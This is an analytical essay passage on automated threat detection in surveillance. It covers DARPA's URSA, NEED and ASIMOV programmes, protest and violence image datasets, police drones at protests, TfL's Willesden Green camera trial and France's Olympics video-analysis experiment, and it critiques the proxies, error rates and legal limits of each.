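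Social scientists could not supply the missing rates. URSA had behavioural psychologists and models of how people respond, but Root said there was little data on encounters of this kind because nobody had tried them. The social science would have to develop alongside the software. He was convinced that somebody should try URSA, but not that it would work. He saw the alternative as continuing to send soldiers and civilians into surprise encounters in which either might die.

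His complaint that contractors "just want a number" was about measuring harm. Warning shots can do more harm than a spoken message, and the software's designers needed to express that difference numerically. When the drone chooses between giving another warning and calling its supervisor, it has to weigh the harm of the warning against what it might learn. How much to frighten a harmless person in order to learn a little more about him is a moral question, and designers who set a number would be deciding it in advance for every street where the drone flew.

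Root said the result would "absolutely not" be right, but that it would be better than the nothing soldiers have now. That doesn't follow, because soldiers already use signs, flares and their own judgement at checkpoints, and a wrong number could make their judgement worse. Without an estimate, a soldier knows that he is unsure. He may stop looking for other explanations if his screen shows a high-confidence estimate that counts the same mistake three times.

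### The ethics panel and the human decision

DARPA set up a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics before it awarded the contracts. The panel met every three months and gave written technical guidance. Root told Defense One that the agency would normally consider ethical questions at the end of a programme, if at all. He said he did not know whether the technology would work but knew that it would be "far more ethical", though nobody had yet tested the system on people. Neither he nor Paul Scharre, a panel member from the Center for a New American Security think tank, named any design change that the panel had brought about.

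Scharre praised DARPA for asking for advice early, when it can still affect what engineers build. But he was less comfortable with automation that makes a judgement than with automation that presents facts to people. He said it is hard to tell whether a person is a combatant, and that machines lack the context to do it well.

It would have been difficult to keep URSA's summaries factual. A summary that said "He ignored three warnings" instead of "He did not change direction after three signals" would sound almost the same, but it would assume that he noticed and understood the warnings. Kitware, a computer vision company that worked on URSA, wrote that users of such a system need to know what other conditions would fit the same observations. If a summary listed deafness, a language barrier and a missing child as possible explanations alongside hostile intent, the supervisor would have a real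 chance to disagree with the machine.

DARPA promised that people would make the final decision on whether to escalate or reduce the response to a perceived threat, and Root said the autonomy would never act on its own. In the agency's scenario, however, the supervisor gets the alert only after the drones have issued two warnings, set off a flash-bang and flown into the man's path. This may be because, in Root's account, machines would work with more freedom while suspicion was low, and people would take closer control as it rose. But the drones' own tests raise the suspicion, so they have already selected most of the evidence by the time a person steps in.

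A DARPA budget request from the year before the interview shows what such a label could lead to. In *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), the agency asked for $15 million for fiscal year 2019 for Persistent Deterrence in Urban Environments, a plan for drones and ground robots to patrol city districts openly and deter enemy activity. Some drones would carry lethal as well as non-lethal means, and the force used would depend partly on confidence that a person was "engaged in nefarious behavior". The request does not mention URSA, and the two may be unconnected. But in such a system, an error that turned 0.4% into 6% could change what a drone did to someone.

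### What URSA delivered

DARPA divided URSA into two phases over 36 months. Nextgov named Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems Co., SRI International and Soar Technology as the four contractors for the first phase. Their contracts, awarded in December 2018 and January 2019, totalled $22.6 million. Each contractor was to experiment in simulation, augmented reality and the field, then demonstrate its approach after 18 months. Root expected to keep about two of the four.

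According to Kitware, one of Soar Technology's subcontractors, only the team led by Soar Technology continued past the first phase. Kitware counts three teams in that phase rather than four. Its part was to detect people in video from fixed cameras, drones and ground vehicles, recognise them when they reappeared, and work out what they were doing. The team planned field tests from 2020 to the spring of 2022. That fits the 36-month schedule, so URSA probably ended around spring 2022.

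Kitware called the first phase successful but gave no error rates. On its programme page, DARPA still describes URSA's aims but mentions no results, end date or handover to the armed forces. The agency does not appear to have published a final report, so there is no public figure for how often the drones mistook harmless people for hostile ones, or for how often people obeyed the drones. Data on how often people obeyed would help anyone replace the invented 80% and 20% with real rates.

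### A library of encounters

In October 2020, *DARPA to Seek Studies for Simplified Urban Operations* (Martin, 2020) reported that DARPA planned to commission studies on simplifying military engagements in cities. This seems to have been the call for Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED), a programme to build a library of encounters between robots and residents. Route Fifty, which covered the call, reported that machine vision could not yet tell threats from non-threats by passive observation alone.

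DARPA asked each applicant to describe 10 encounters that might reveal a threat such as an ambush, smuggling or someone planting explosives. For each one, the applicant had to state its purpose, the type of vehicle, how far the encounter might escalate tensions, the expected responses and how the vehicle would detect them. The vehicles would have to rely on fairly simple observations, such as a person's pose, whether the person was running or standing, and whether they turned round when asked.

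In one example, a person at a bus stop might be watching a possible target, and a robot could block his view. If he moved to keep watching, that would suggest surveillance, while a passenger would be more likely to stay seated. This is a better test than repeating a warning, because the robot interferes with something a spy needs and a passenger may not. It is also gentler than a flash-bang. But passengers look down the road for the bus, and some people would get up simply because a robot had parked in front of them. The test's value depends on how much more often spies move than passengers do, which again somebody would have to measure.

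Applicants planned their encounters for URSA's test site, where commanders would judge whether the encounters produced more useful intelligence. DARPA set no accuracy target. It would compare the results with those of people working unaided or with only passive detection. This would test whether the robots improve on what soldiers already do, and it avoids an arbitrary pass mark. But a method can beat unaided soldiers and still be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Tests with volunteers playing attackers would also have the same weak ground truth as the airport sensor trials.

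### Scoring weapons on military values

DARPA's later programme, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), is developing standard tests of how ethically difficult a situation is and whether an autonomous weapon is ready to act in it. It does not try to build a machine that recognises threats. DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors for the work that December, including Lockheed Martin, the University of New South Wales and Kitware.

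DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel during operations. A central part of this is following the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants the operation to achieve. The tests must also reflect the law of war and the orders on using force.

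The contractors break each of the US Defense Department's five principles for AI, that systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, into things they can measure. They then generate artificial scenes as a camera, laser sensor or radar would record them, and run an existing targeting program on them. The benchmark covers the program's intermediate steps as well as its final decision, so the program has to be at least partly open to inspection. Later scenes are harder, with civilians close to the target, changing rules or a deceptive enemy. The output is a readiness level for each principle.

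DARPA set targets for these benchmarks on two main measures, coverage and repeatability. Coverage is the share of test cases that a benchmark can assess, and should reach 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability is how consistent the scores stay when a scene changes slightly, and should reach 68% and then 95%. In DARPA's example, a benchmark that gives the same scores in 30 of 50 similar cases has a repeatability of 60%.

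That example measures consistency, but a benchmark could be consistently wrong. Elsewhere in the same call, DARPA defines repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the "correct level", which is far more demanding because someone has to know the correct level first. The definition of coverage has a similar gap because it counts cases that the benchmark measures "correctly, or without outputting an error", and software can produce a wrong answer without reporting an error.

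DARPA suggests that researchers may one day count ethical false positives and false negatives much as they count a classifier's mistakes. This is possible in an artificial scene, because its designer can decide that the man with the pole is an attacker. The agency wants to measure how weapons reason about such a scene, and says it is less concerned with how well their software detects and recognises objects. A weapon could therefore score highly for respecting civilians and still kill one in a real street because it mistook him for a combatant. Commander's intent cannot prevent this, because a machine can follow an order to spare civilians only if it can tell who they are.

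When DARPA announced the contracts, T. J. Klausutis, who manages ASIMOV, said nobody knew whether its aim was possible. He called the programme "wildly aspirational", but thought it might at least help researchers agree on which questions to ask. DARPA promised that the work would be public and that anyone would be able to test the resulting tools. It planned two phases of 12 months each, which would run to about the end of 2026 if the first began with the announcement.

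## Recognising protest and violence in images of crowds

Software that watches people usually learns its categories from labelled pictures. Two older studies show in detail how researchers made the labels for crowds. In one, paid workers sorted photographs from social media, and in the other, volunteers acted out violence while a drone filmed them.

### How a photograph came to count as protest

In *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images*, Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo (2017) wanted to study protests rather than police them. Official figures on injuries and arrests were often inaccurate or missing, so they hoped to estimate how violent a protest had been from photographs posted on Twitter.

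The researchers started with 10,000 images from Google searches for words such as "protest" and "riot" and for the names of recent movements. They trained a rough classifier to tell these from images of concerts and stadiums, discarded the poor matches, and ran the classifier on random Twitter photographs to find more candidates. Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then judged whether each image contained a protester or protest activity, and a third judged it if they disagreed. The finished dataset has 40,764 images, of which 11,659 are labelled as protest images.

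The paper treats whether someone is a protester as an objective yes-or-no question but does not define the term. In practice, a person counted as a protester if two out of three strangers would call them one. This works for a crowd with placards outside a parliament, but a silent vigil may look like people waiting for a bus. The researchers also classed images of flash mobs as misleading because they only resembled protest, although the UN Human Rights Committee lists flash mobs among the gatherings protected by the right of peaceful assembly.

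The workers also marked ten visible attributes of the protest images, such as signs, fire, police, children, flags and night-time. The researchers trained a single neural network to predict all these labels and kept a fifth of the images for testing. Given a random protest image and a random non-protest image, the network gives the protest image a higher protest score about 97% of the time. The same measure was 98% for fire but 81% for children. Protest images made up 29% of the dataset, and they are surely much rarer among the photographs people post every day, so a larger share of the network's detections would be wrong in ordinary use.

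### What the violence score measures

To rate violence, the researchers showed workers two protest images at a time and asked which looked more violent. Each image appeared in ten pairs, making 58,295 pairs, and ten workers judged each pair.

They turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that can also rank chess players from their results. It gives each image a positive number and assumes that the probability of a worker choosing image A over image B is

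P(A over B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two images' numbers. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, about three in four workers should choose A. A computer looks for the numbers that best fit all the choices. Because the pairs overlap, it can also compare images that no worker saw side by side. The researchers reported the results as scores between 0 and 1.

Doubling all the numbers leaves every probability unchanged, so only the ratios between them matter. The scores therefore rank the images but don't show that any of them depicts violence. If all 11,659 images had shown peaceful marches, some would still have scored highest. A police force that sent officers whenever the score passed 0.7 would be relying on a position in a ranking of photographs, which has no fixed relation to how much harm anyone is doing.

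On the test images, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the workers' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between two separate groups of workers was lower, at 0.72. The network could do better because it was predicting the combined scores of all the workers, in which individual differences partly cancel out. The 0.90 figure measures how well the network predicts how violent an image will look to viewers. The researchers did not check the scores of individual images against injuries or damage, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how violent a protest was.

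Perceived violence correlated positively with fire (0.57), police (0.37) and night (0.21), and negatively with signs (−0.48). An image of police may look violent because officers are beating someone, or because viewers expect trouble wherever police gather. When Won and colleagues compared photographs from five protest movements, those from Venezuela got the highest scores. They found this unsurprising because protests there had been "violently repressed". A crowd could therefore score highly because police had attacked it.

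The network also made mistakes of its own. At a "die-in", protesters lie on the ground and pretend to be dead. Anyone who knows the custom would see a peaceful protest, but the researchers suspected that the network had mistaken the protesters for people who were really wounded.

A separate program estimated the sex, race and expression of the faces in the images. Perceived violence correlated positively with faces the program classed as Black (0.19) and negatively with faces it classed as white (−0.17). The researchers suggested that some groups might take part in more violent protests, or that the protests they attended might differ in other ways. Viewers could also have judged the same conduct more violent when the people were Black. The correlations cannot separate these explanations, but if viewers were biased, a network trained to predict their choices would learn the bias.

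The dataset is still in use, and later researchers have examined what its scores reflect. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) ran 2,343 of the protest images through a classifier of political perspectives. It found that features that raise perceived violence, such as fire and police, are typical of images aligned with conservative audiences, while signs are typical of images aligned with liberal ones. But since nobody recorded the politics of the workers who originally scored the images, the dataset cannot show whether Democrats and Republicans would score the same photograph differently.

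*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) uses the images to test whether darkness itself makes a protest look violent. The paper predicts that the true effect will be small, because a night-time photograph could in principle be turned into a daytime one without changing what anybody in it is doing, but it allows that the change might still affect how violent the scene looks. If it does, a camera that applied the score would rate the same march as more violent after sunset.

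*Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026) first trains on over 100,000 news images that Google's image-recognition software had labelled as protest with high confidence, so that software determines what counts as protest at this stage. It then trains and tests on the 2017 images.

### Acted violence under a drone

In *Eye in the Sky*, Singh, Patil and Omkar (2018) tried to label individuals. They presented their system as a way for police to find violent people in public areas and large gatherings.

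Twenty-five volunteers aged 18 to 25 acted out five kinds of violence: punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting and strangling. A small drone photographed them from heights of 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. Each of the 2,000 images shows between two and ten people. Of the 10,863 figures in total, 5,124 were acting violently.

The system uses one network to find the people in the image and a second to mark 14 points on each body, such as the elbows and knees. The software joins these points into a stick figure and measures the angles between the limbs. A classifier then uses the angles to assign each person to one of the five violent activities or to a neutral class. The angles are the proxy for violence, and the classifier has no other information about what the person is doing.

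The first network found 97% of the people. The second placed 88% of the body points within five pixels of the right position, but only about 60% of the wrists, which matter most for telling a hand holding a knife from one that is waving. The full system classified 88.8% of people correctly, about 11 percentage points more than an earlier system. It did best on kicking (94%) and worst on shooting (82%) and strangling (85%), two actions that the researchers said looked alike.

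Accuracy fell as more people in the image were acting violently:

| Violent people in the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% |
| 2 | 90.6% |
| 3 | 88.3% |
| 4 | 87.8% |
| 5 | 84.0% |

Singh and colleagues thought the software might be missing some people or misjudging their poses in images with more people. They called the results encouraging because real images usually contain several people. But their test images showed at most ten people, while a protest can put hundreds in view, many partly hidden behind others.

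Even without the crowding, staged punches would be weak evidence of how the system performs in a real crowd. The volunteers knew which activity to show and had every reason to make it clear. People at a protest, however, hug, dance, pull friends up off the ground and raise their arms to protect their heads. A classifier that has never had to distinguish a hug from a strangling may confuse the two. The researchers also divided the figures at random between training and testing. With about 420 figures per volunteer, the same people almost certainly appeared in both sets, so the test does not measure how the system would perform on people it was not trained on.

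The proportion of violent people in the images was also far too high, at nearly half. The paper does not report separate accuracy rates for violent and harmless people, but if the system is right about 88.8% of each, about 88% of the people it labelled violent in the test images would be violent. At the same rates, in a march of 10,000 people with 10 violent ones, it would flag about 9 of the 10 and about 1,120 harmless people, so less than 1% of those flagged would be violent.

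Newer datasets are larger but share some of these weaknesses. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drone research, lists a collection of 67,428 recordings for recognising human actions from drones, made with 119 people. Research on detecting violence still relies on short clips, according to *FuseMamba-VD* (2025), which describes one dataset with 1,000 violent and 1,000 non-violent videos and another that its makers trimmed to the five seconds around each incident. The paper's software crops each frame to the area containing all detected people, on the grounds that violence usually involves more than one person. This removes the background from footage of a fight in an empty car park, but it would keep nearly all of the frame at a protest.

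*Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) describes software that counts the people in a crowd and follows each of them as the drone moves, without judging whether anyone is violent. Strict rules on flying over crowds made new footage hard to get, so the researchers used internet videos of shopping streets and tourist attractions. Counting people is a much better task for a camera than judging violence, because another person can check the count by looking at the same picture.

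### What the law counts as violence

The legal definition of violence at a protest is much narrower than what looks violent to viewers. Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects peaceful assembly. In its general comment on the article, the UN Human Rights Committee explains that violence typically means participants using physical force against others that is likely to cause injury, death or serious damage to property. Pushing, shoving and blocking traffic do not count.

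An assembly stops being peaceful only when violence in it is widespread and serious. The Committee does not say what share of the crowd that requires. Below that level, one participant's violence should not count against the other participants or the organisers. A man who throws a rock can lose the protection of Article 21, but the woman next to him keeps it. He keeps his other rights under the treaty, which still limit what the police may do to him.

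An assembly does not stop being peaceful because the police, agents provocateurs working for them or hostile members of the public attack it. A system would therefore have to establish who used force against whom, which the 2017 score does not record.

The Committee holds that the police may not stop and search someone merely because they associate that person with a peaceful assembly, so a correct "protester" label is not a ground for a search. The police may disperse an assembly only if it is no longer peaceful, if it causes serious and sustained disruption, even peacefully, or if there is clear evidence of an imminent threat of serious violence that they could not deal with by lesser means, such as arresting particular people. The Committee rules out using fully autonomous weapons at assemblies where they could use lethal force on participants without meaningful human intervention.

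### Telling people apart in one frame

Suppose a drone photographs a march. A bin is burning and a line of police stands across the road. A journalist in a helmet points a long camera lens at the officers. A medic in a gas mask kneels over an injured man with both hands pressed to his neck. A bystander who has just left a shop covers her head with her arms. A counter-protester with a placard shouts at the marchers and shoves one of them. Behind them, a marcher throws a bottle at the police.

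The 2017 network would give the whole picture one violence score. The fire and the police would probably raise it and the placard lower it. The score doesn't describe any of these people individually, so an officer who read it as a description of the marchers would wrongly blame them all for one bottle and a burning bin.

The drone system would label each person by pose. It could mistake the journalist's outstretched arms for shooting, the class it identified least accurately. The law allows her to be there and record the police, and the Committee says this right continues even after the authorities have dispersed the assembly. A system told to find people who ignored the order to leave would correctly identify her, but the police would be wrong to treat her as a participant who had refused to go.

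The medic's pose resembles strangling. Wearing a gas mask does not by itself make someone's conduct violent, and the police have a duty to protect medical staff. A red cross on his bag might help a camera recognise him, although anyone can sew one on and his body may hide it from above. A few seconds of video would be more useful, because they might show the patient falling before the medic reached him.

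The bystander is hard to classify because she is behaving just as a frightened marcher would. Legally, she is a participant only if she has joined the gathering for a purpose such as expressing a view. If she stayed and began to chant, she would become a participant, but a camera might not detect the change. The law gives spontaneous participants the same protection as those who planned to come.

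The counter-protester would count as a protester in the 2017 dataset because he is holding a sign. The Committee would also count him as one, because it treats a counter-demonstration as a separate assembly. His shove is not violence in the legal sense. If he punched the marcher, the police would have to protect the march from him, and the punch would not count against the march. Yet the same punch could raise the picture's violence score and make the march look more dangerous because someone had attacked it.

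The conduct of the man with the bottle comes closest to the legal meaning of violence. Throwing was not one of the five activities that the volunteers acted out, so the drone system would have to label him as neutral or as carrying out some other kind of attack.

### Police drones over protests in 2026

Police in the United States now often fly drones over protests, but published accounts of these flights describe officers watching video rather than software labelling people as violent. Flight records in The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026) show that the Los Angeles Police Department launched drones at least 31 times on 31 January, over a protest against immigration raids, and 32 times on 28 March, over a protest against the Trump administration. The drones began circling at 2 p.m. on 28 March, three and a half hours before the police ordered the crowd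 to leave.

Michael Hackman, the detective who manages the LAPD's drones, told the department's civilian commission that flights over peaceful protests provided "crowd awareness, crowd behavior assessments and crowd size assessments". A camera can measure a crowd's size, but assessing its behaviour requires a rule about which behaviour matters, and the department's public page on the programme contains no such rule. LAist's *LAPD is using drones more than ever to watch crowds during protests* (2026) reports that Hackman linked one of the March flights to a person who might have been throwing objects. A police lieutenant told The Intercept that 99% of flights to protests followed a commander's report of a crime, but would not discuss individual flights.

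The drones can do more than the police say they use them for. Their maker, Skydio, says the cameras can detect a person from over 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) and identify an individual from over 2,500 feet. In a 2025 demonstration by its chief executive, two officers ran eight drones that tracked licence plates and automatically followed people of interest. There is no public evidence that the department used automatic following over these two protests.

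Police are adopting automation most widely for flying drones. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies, most of them police, had permission to run drones that travel to a scene without a pilot steering them, according to Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the outlet that a person often still manages the video feed. The software that picks the route does not assess the people below, but it lets a few officers watch many more places.

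Police have good reasons to want drones. LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* describes sending one to an emergency call so that police know what to expect before they arrive and can send fewer officers if the danger is small. The department made the programme permanent in August 2026. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* also mentions using drones to search for missing people and view burning buildings. At a protest, a drone could show where a crush was developing or help officers pick out a rock-thrower without moving against the whole crowd, which is closer to what the Committee asks for than clearing the street.

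Drones also pose a physical risk. DroneXL (2025) reported that New York police flew several drones without parachutes over marchers at 200 feet, months after one of the same model had crashed on a police station roof and caught fire.

Critics worry more about the footage. Biometric Update warns that people may stay away from lawful protests if they cannot tell whether a drone is recording them or how long the police will keep the video. It also notes that a supplier can add new analysis through a software update after a city has approved the drone for something else. In The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, experts say that AI can go through hours of protest video in minutes, which makes it easier to track down a participant long afterwards, including by matching faces. DroneLife (2025) reported that the Texas state police promised not to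 use images from their flights over the "No Kings" protests of 2025 to identify or investigate individuals. By contrast, *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) calls the drone policy proposed by the San Francisco police so vague that it could permit general surveillance of the city.

Los Angeles has a more specific rule that bars officers from using drones to record protests "for the purpose of identifying participants not engaged in unlawful conduct". The rule depends on the officer's purpose when recording, but the department keeps any footage indefinitely, and someone may later want it for another purpose. The protection also appears to end for anyone who stays after an order to disperse, since staying is unlawful. Police arrested 75 people after the March protest, 74 of them only for failing to leave.

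## Cameras told to watch for weapons, aggression and abandoned bags

Some operators set their camera software to report an event or an object, such as someone on a railway track or a bag with nobody near it, which is easier than picking out violent people. A person in a control room then has to judge whether what was reported matters and decide what to do. That person can usually see within seconds whether there really is a bag, whereas nobody could see mal-intent by looking at an airport passenger.

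### Raised arms at Willesden Green

From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) tested 11 algorithms on live camera footage at Willesden Green, a Tube station in north-west London. The software looked for people falling onto the tracks, dodging fares, brandishing guns or knives, or behaving aggressively. WIRED obtained documents on the trial through a freedom of information request. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, WIRED reported that the system issued more than 44,000 alerts, or about 120 a day, and that station staff received 19,000 of them in real time.

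Aggression is harder to point to than a knife or a person on the tracks. According to the TfL report quoted in Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*, TfL "wanted to include acts of aggression" but could not detect them successfully. TfL gave a lack of training data as one reason and redacted the others before releasing the document. Instead, the system sent an alert when someone raised their arms, which TfL described as a "common behaviour linked to acts of aggression".

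PoliticsHome's *Test tube* explains the link by noting that people often raise their arms in violent situations, for example to surrender. On that reasoning, the alert would often single out the victim of a robbery rather than the robber, and a man holding a knife at waist height would not set it off. Singling out the wrong person hardly matters to a guard who only needs to know which screen to look at, but it would matter a great deal if anyone kept the alert as a record of who had been aggressive.

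Substituting raised arms for aggression also changed what counted as an error. If software is told to report raised arms, it is correct to flag a man waving to a friend, even though he is not being aggressive. TfL could have checked every alert against the footage and found that the software recognised raised arms almost perfectly, without learning how often raised arms accompanied an assault. PoliticsHome reports that the proxy sometimes produced false positives.

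A British Transport Police officer apparently brought firearms to the station to help train the cameras to detect weapons. This was a poor substitute for real cases, because the officer wanted the cameras to see the guns and was not trying to hide them. No real incident during the trial gave TfL a chance to check whether the detection worked.

### Eight events in a French decree

France's Olympics law of 19 May 2023 allowed an experiment with software that analyses camera images in real time at sporting, recreational and cultural events, and on the transport serving them, where there was a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree that August listed eight things the software could look for. The law banned facial recognition, any other use of biometrics, and links to other databases of personal data. The software could only draw attention to what it detected, and nobody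 could make a decision about an individual based on an alert alone.

The government took the list from a risk analysis for the Games, which ranked lone gunmen, suspicious objects, intruders and dangerously dense crowds among the most serious risks. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used software from Wintics, while the city of Cannes used software from Videtics. SNCF had only a few dozen people to watch about 70,000 cameras.

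An official committee followed the experiment for about nine months. The table summarises its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025). The SNCF figures cover six deployments over 56 days.

| Event | Performance | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden or sensitive zone | Generally satisfactory | SNCF: 233 of 893 alerts false (26%) |
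| Moving in the wrong direction | Generally satisfactory | Paris police, Paralympics: none of 21 false |
| Too many people in one place | Generally satisfactory | Paris police, Paralympics: 42 of 401 false (10%) |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain | Paris police, Paralympics: 2 alerts, neither false |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | SNCF: 423 of 629 false (67%) |
| Weapon | Uneven | Only Cannes tested it; many false alerts |
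| Fire | Very poor | Paris police, Paralympics: 3 of 7 false |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor | Paris police dropped it after early tests |

### Why a forbidden zone is easier than an abandoned bag

To detect an intruder, a technician marks an area on the camera's picture and the software checks whether a person is inside it, which amounts to the rule "nobody beyond this fence". Most of the errors were geometrical. A flat picture loses depth, so a passenger standing safely on a platform may seem to have his head and chest over the track. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, moving branches, animals and insects also set off alerts. Technicians could reduce such errors by redrawing the zone or choosing a better camera.

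Detecting direction and density also requires little interpretation, although the software miscounted people who stood close together. Even a simple rule can be set up wrongly. At the Nice-Cannes marathon, the direction detector worked in reverse, and nobody managed to correct it before the race ended.

An abandoned bag is harder to recognise because "abandoned" describes its relation to a person who has gone. The software needs a proxy, such as a bag with nobody beside it for a minute. That rule produces a false alert when the owner is sitting just out of shot, is wearing clothes the same colour as the wall, or has his legs hidden behind his luggage. It also misses an abandoned bag if a stranger stops next to it. To protect passengers' privacy, the software does not identify people, so it cannot tell the stranger from the owner. Some RATP staff asked for a way to follow individuals without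 biometrics, which might help with bags but would also turn an object detector into a tool for tracking people.

During the Olympics, SNCF found only 21 of 270 alerts for abandoned objects (8%) to be relevant. Another 168 were false, including 94 triggered by station furniture and 35 by things like puddles and reflections. The remaining 81 correctly identified cleaning and maintenance equipment that nobody needed to worry about. SNCF had to add its own rule to decide which alerts were relevant. A bucket or broom did not count, because anyone could see what it contained or that it was empty, but a suitcase, an opaque bin bag or a gas cylinder might.

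The software also sometimes mistook people sitting or standing still for abandoned objects, and the Comité d'évaluation noted that this happened particularly with homeless people. An instruction to look only for objects can therefore still lead guards to some groups of people more often than others.

To detect a person on the ground, the software has to distinguish someone who has collapsed from someone who chose to lie down, which is again a question of purpose. But it often failed at the earlier step of recognising a person. In Paris it confused people with any object of a similar size, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person. Fire is well defined and involves no question of purpose, yet the software confused it with car lights, flashing beacons, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise, which can look similar on camera.

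At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, weapon-detection software raised gun alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying close to their bodies. Results improved later in the year, after the city chose cameras mounted lower down and the supplier adjusted the settings. At the Christmas market the software detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but it also flagged toy guns, bag straps and pushchairs. Wintics had decided not to offer weapon detection because it thought its software was not good enough.

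Detecting the soldiers' rifles was a technical success, but it was of no use to the police, who already knew the soldiers were there. In all the Cannes events, only one alert led officers to check something in person, and they found a blunt katana that someone had won at a funfair stall.

### Correct alerts that did not matter

The committee separated technical from operational false positives. In a technical false positive, the event has not happened, as when the software reports a puddle as a bag. In an operational one, the event has happened but is of no interest, as when a maintenance worker walks along a track that he is allowed to be on. RATP's figures for the Olympics make it possible to compare the two:

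| Event | Alerts | Technically false | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Too many people in one place | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 (0.3%) |

The software was far better at recognising an intrusion than an abandoned object, but about 99% of the alerts for each were irrelevant. Of the 1,222 correct intrusion alerts, only 11 mattered. More accurate detection would have saved staff some unnecessary checks, but it would not have made a correct alert any more likely to be important.

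RATP also attributed the small number of relevant alerts to staffing during the Games, when stations had so many security staff and helpers that someone was often already dealing with a problem. The proportion of relevant alerts might therefore be higher on an ordinary day.

In Cannes, 17 cameras produced more alarms than police could check. There were 37,194 during the 13-day film festival, about two a minute, day and night, with one municipal police officer on duty at a time. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. All the intruders they spotted were the festival's own security guards. The software used only people's positions, so it could not distinguish the guards from people who were not authorised to be there.

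The screen showed operators what kind of event the software had detected, but did not mark the person or object in the picture. RATP would have liked this marking, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without being influenced. Marking the object would let operators see at once that the "bag" was a puddle, but it might also encourage them to accept the software's answer when in doubt. Timing the same operators with and without the marking, and counting their mistakes, would show which effect was larger.

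### Settings and missed events

Some of the good results reflect how the operators set the threshold. RATP set the software to report only very fast crowd movements, and got no alerts during the Olympics. Operators commonly set the density alarm to go off only for groups of more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. These may have been sensible choices, since staff had no time for constant alarms, but when a detector produces no alerts, its lack of false positives is not evidence that it is accurate.

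To find out what the software missed, someone had to watch the same footage or compare the alerts with other records, which the operators rarely did. SNCF checked its incident reports and found no case where a camera had missed an event of a kind it was set up to detect. This was limited reassurance, because none of the cameras set to detect crowding had a view of the overcrowding that caused trouble at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024.

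The Paris police did not check whether the software had missed events until the committee asked. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols entering the forbidden zone, and the police then confirmed that no other patrol had gone in that day. The committee had also wanted staff to leave a bag or walk into a forbidden area to see whether the software raised an alert.

Such tests are a major advantage of specifying which events to detect. A tester who leaves a bag on a platform creates a real unattended bag, whereas a volunteer carrying a harmless device only pretends to be a smuggler. Testers could leave bags in a hundred places at different times of day and publish the share that the software missed. This would give operators a figure that TSA never had for its behaviour checklist. The method would not work as well for weapons, because a tester might not hide one the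 way an attacker would.

The committee called the software's practical value limited but real. By its count, alerts led to one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, four of them during the Games. RATP passed 62 cases to its security control room, a few of which led staff to intervene. The software was most useful where few people were on the ground, such as a large uninhabited island near the events at Vaires-sur-Marne. RATP also halved the time its staff took to respond to an alert.

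In one case, SNCF security staff reported a person for entering a closed railway tunnel. Their official report named the operator who had seen the offence on screen but did not mention the software that had drawn the operator's attention to the person. The committee explained the omission by saying that a human operator had detected the offence. Someone reading the report later could not tell from it that an algorithm had been involved.

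### From the Olympics to 2030

The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council ruled that the extension was unrelated to the bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission to the Council. The Sénat, France's upper house, concluded that the experiment's results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the software permanent or giving it up. Parliament later extended the experiment to the end of 2027.

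It did so again in the RIPOST law of 18 August 2026, this time to the end of 2030. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports the debate in the upper house that May. Senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie said the software did not work for crowd movements or weapons and was uneven for abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software indispensable and said it only helped operators who had too many screens to watch.

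The committee's findings partly support both of them. De la Gontrie was right about the weak categories, though the trials produced too few alerts for crowd movements to show whether the software could detect them. Nuñez's argument holds for intrusions, where alerts showed operators which of many screens to look at. Neither argument applies to all eight events, and Parliament could have extended the experiment only for the events where the software had worked.

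The new law also covers buildings and places open to the public that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale*, authorisations for permanently threatened sites can last up to three months and can be renewed, but lawyers were still waiting in early October for the minister's list of sites. The law still does not cover protest marches. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the data protection authority's objections to the city of Nice, ruling that no law allowed algorithms to analyse camera images systematically.

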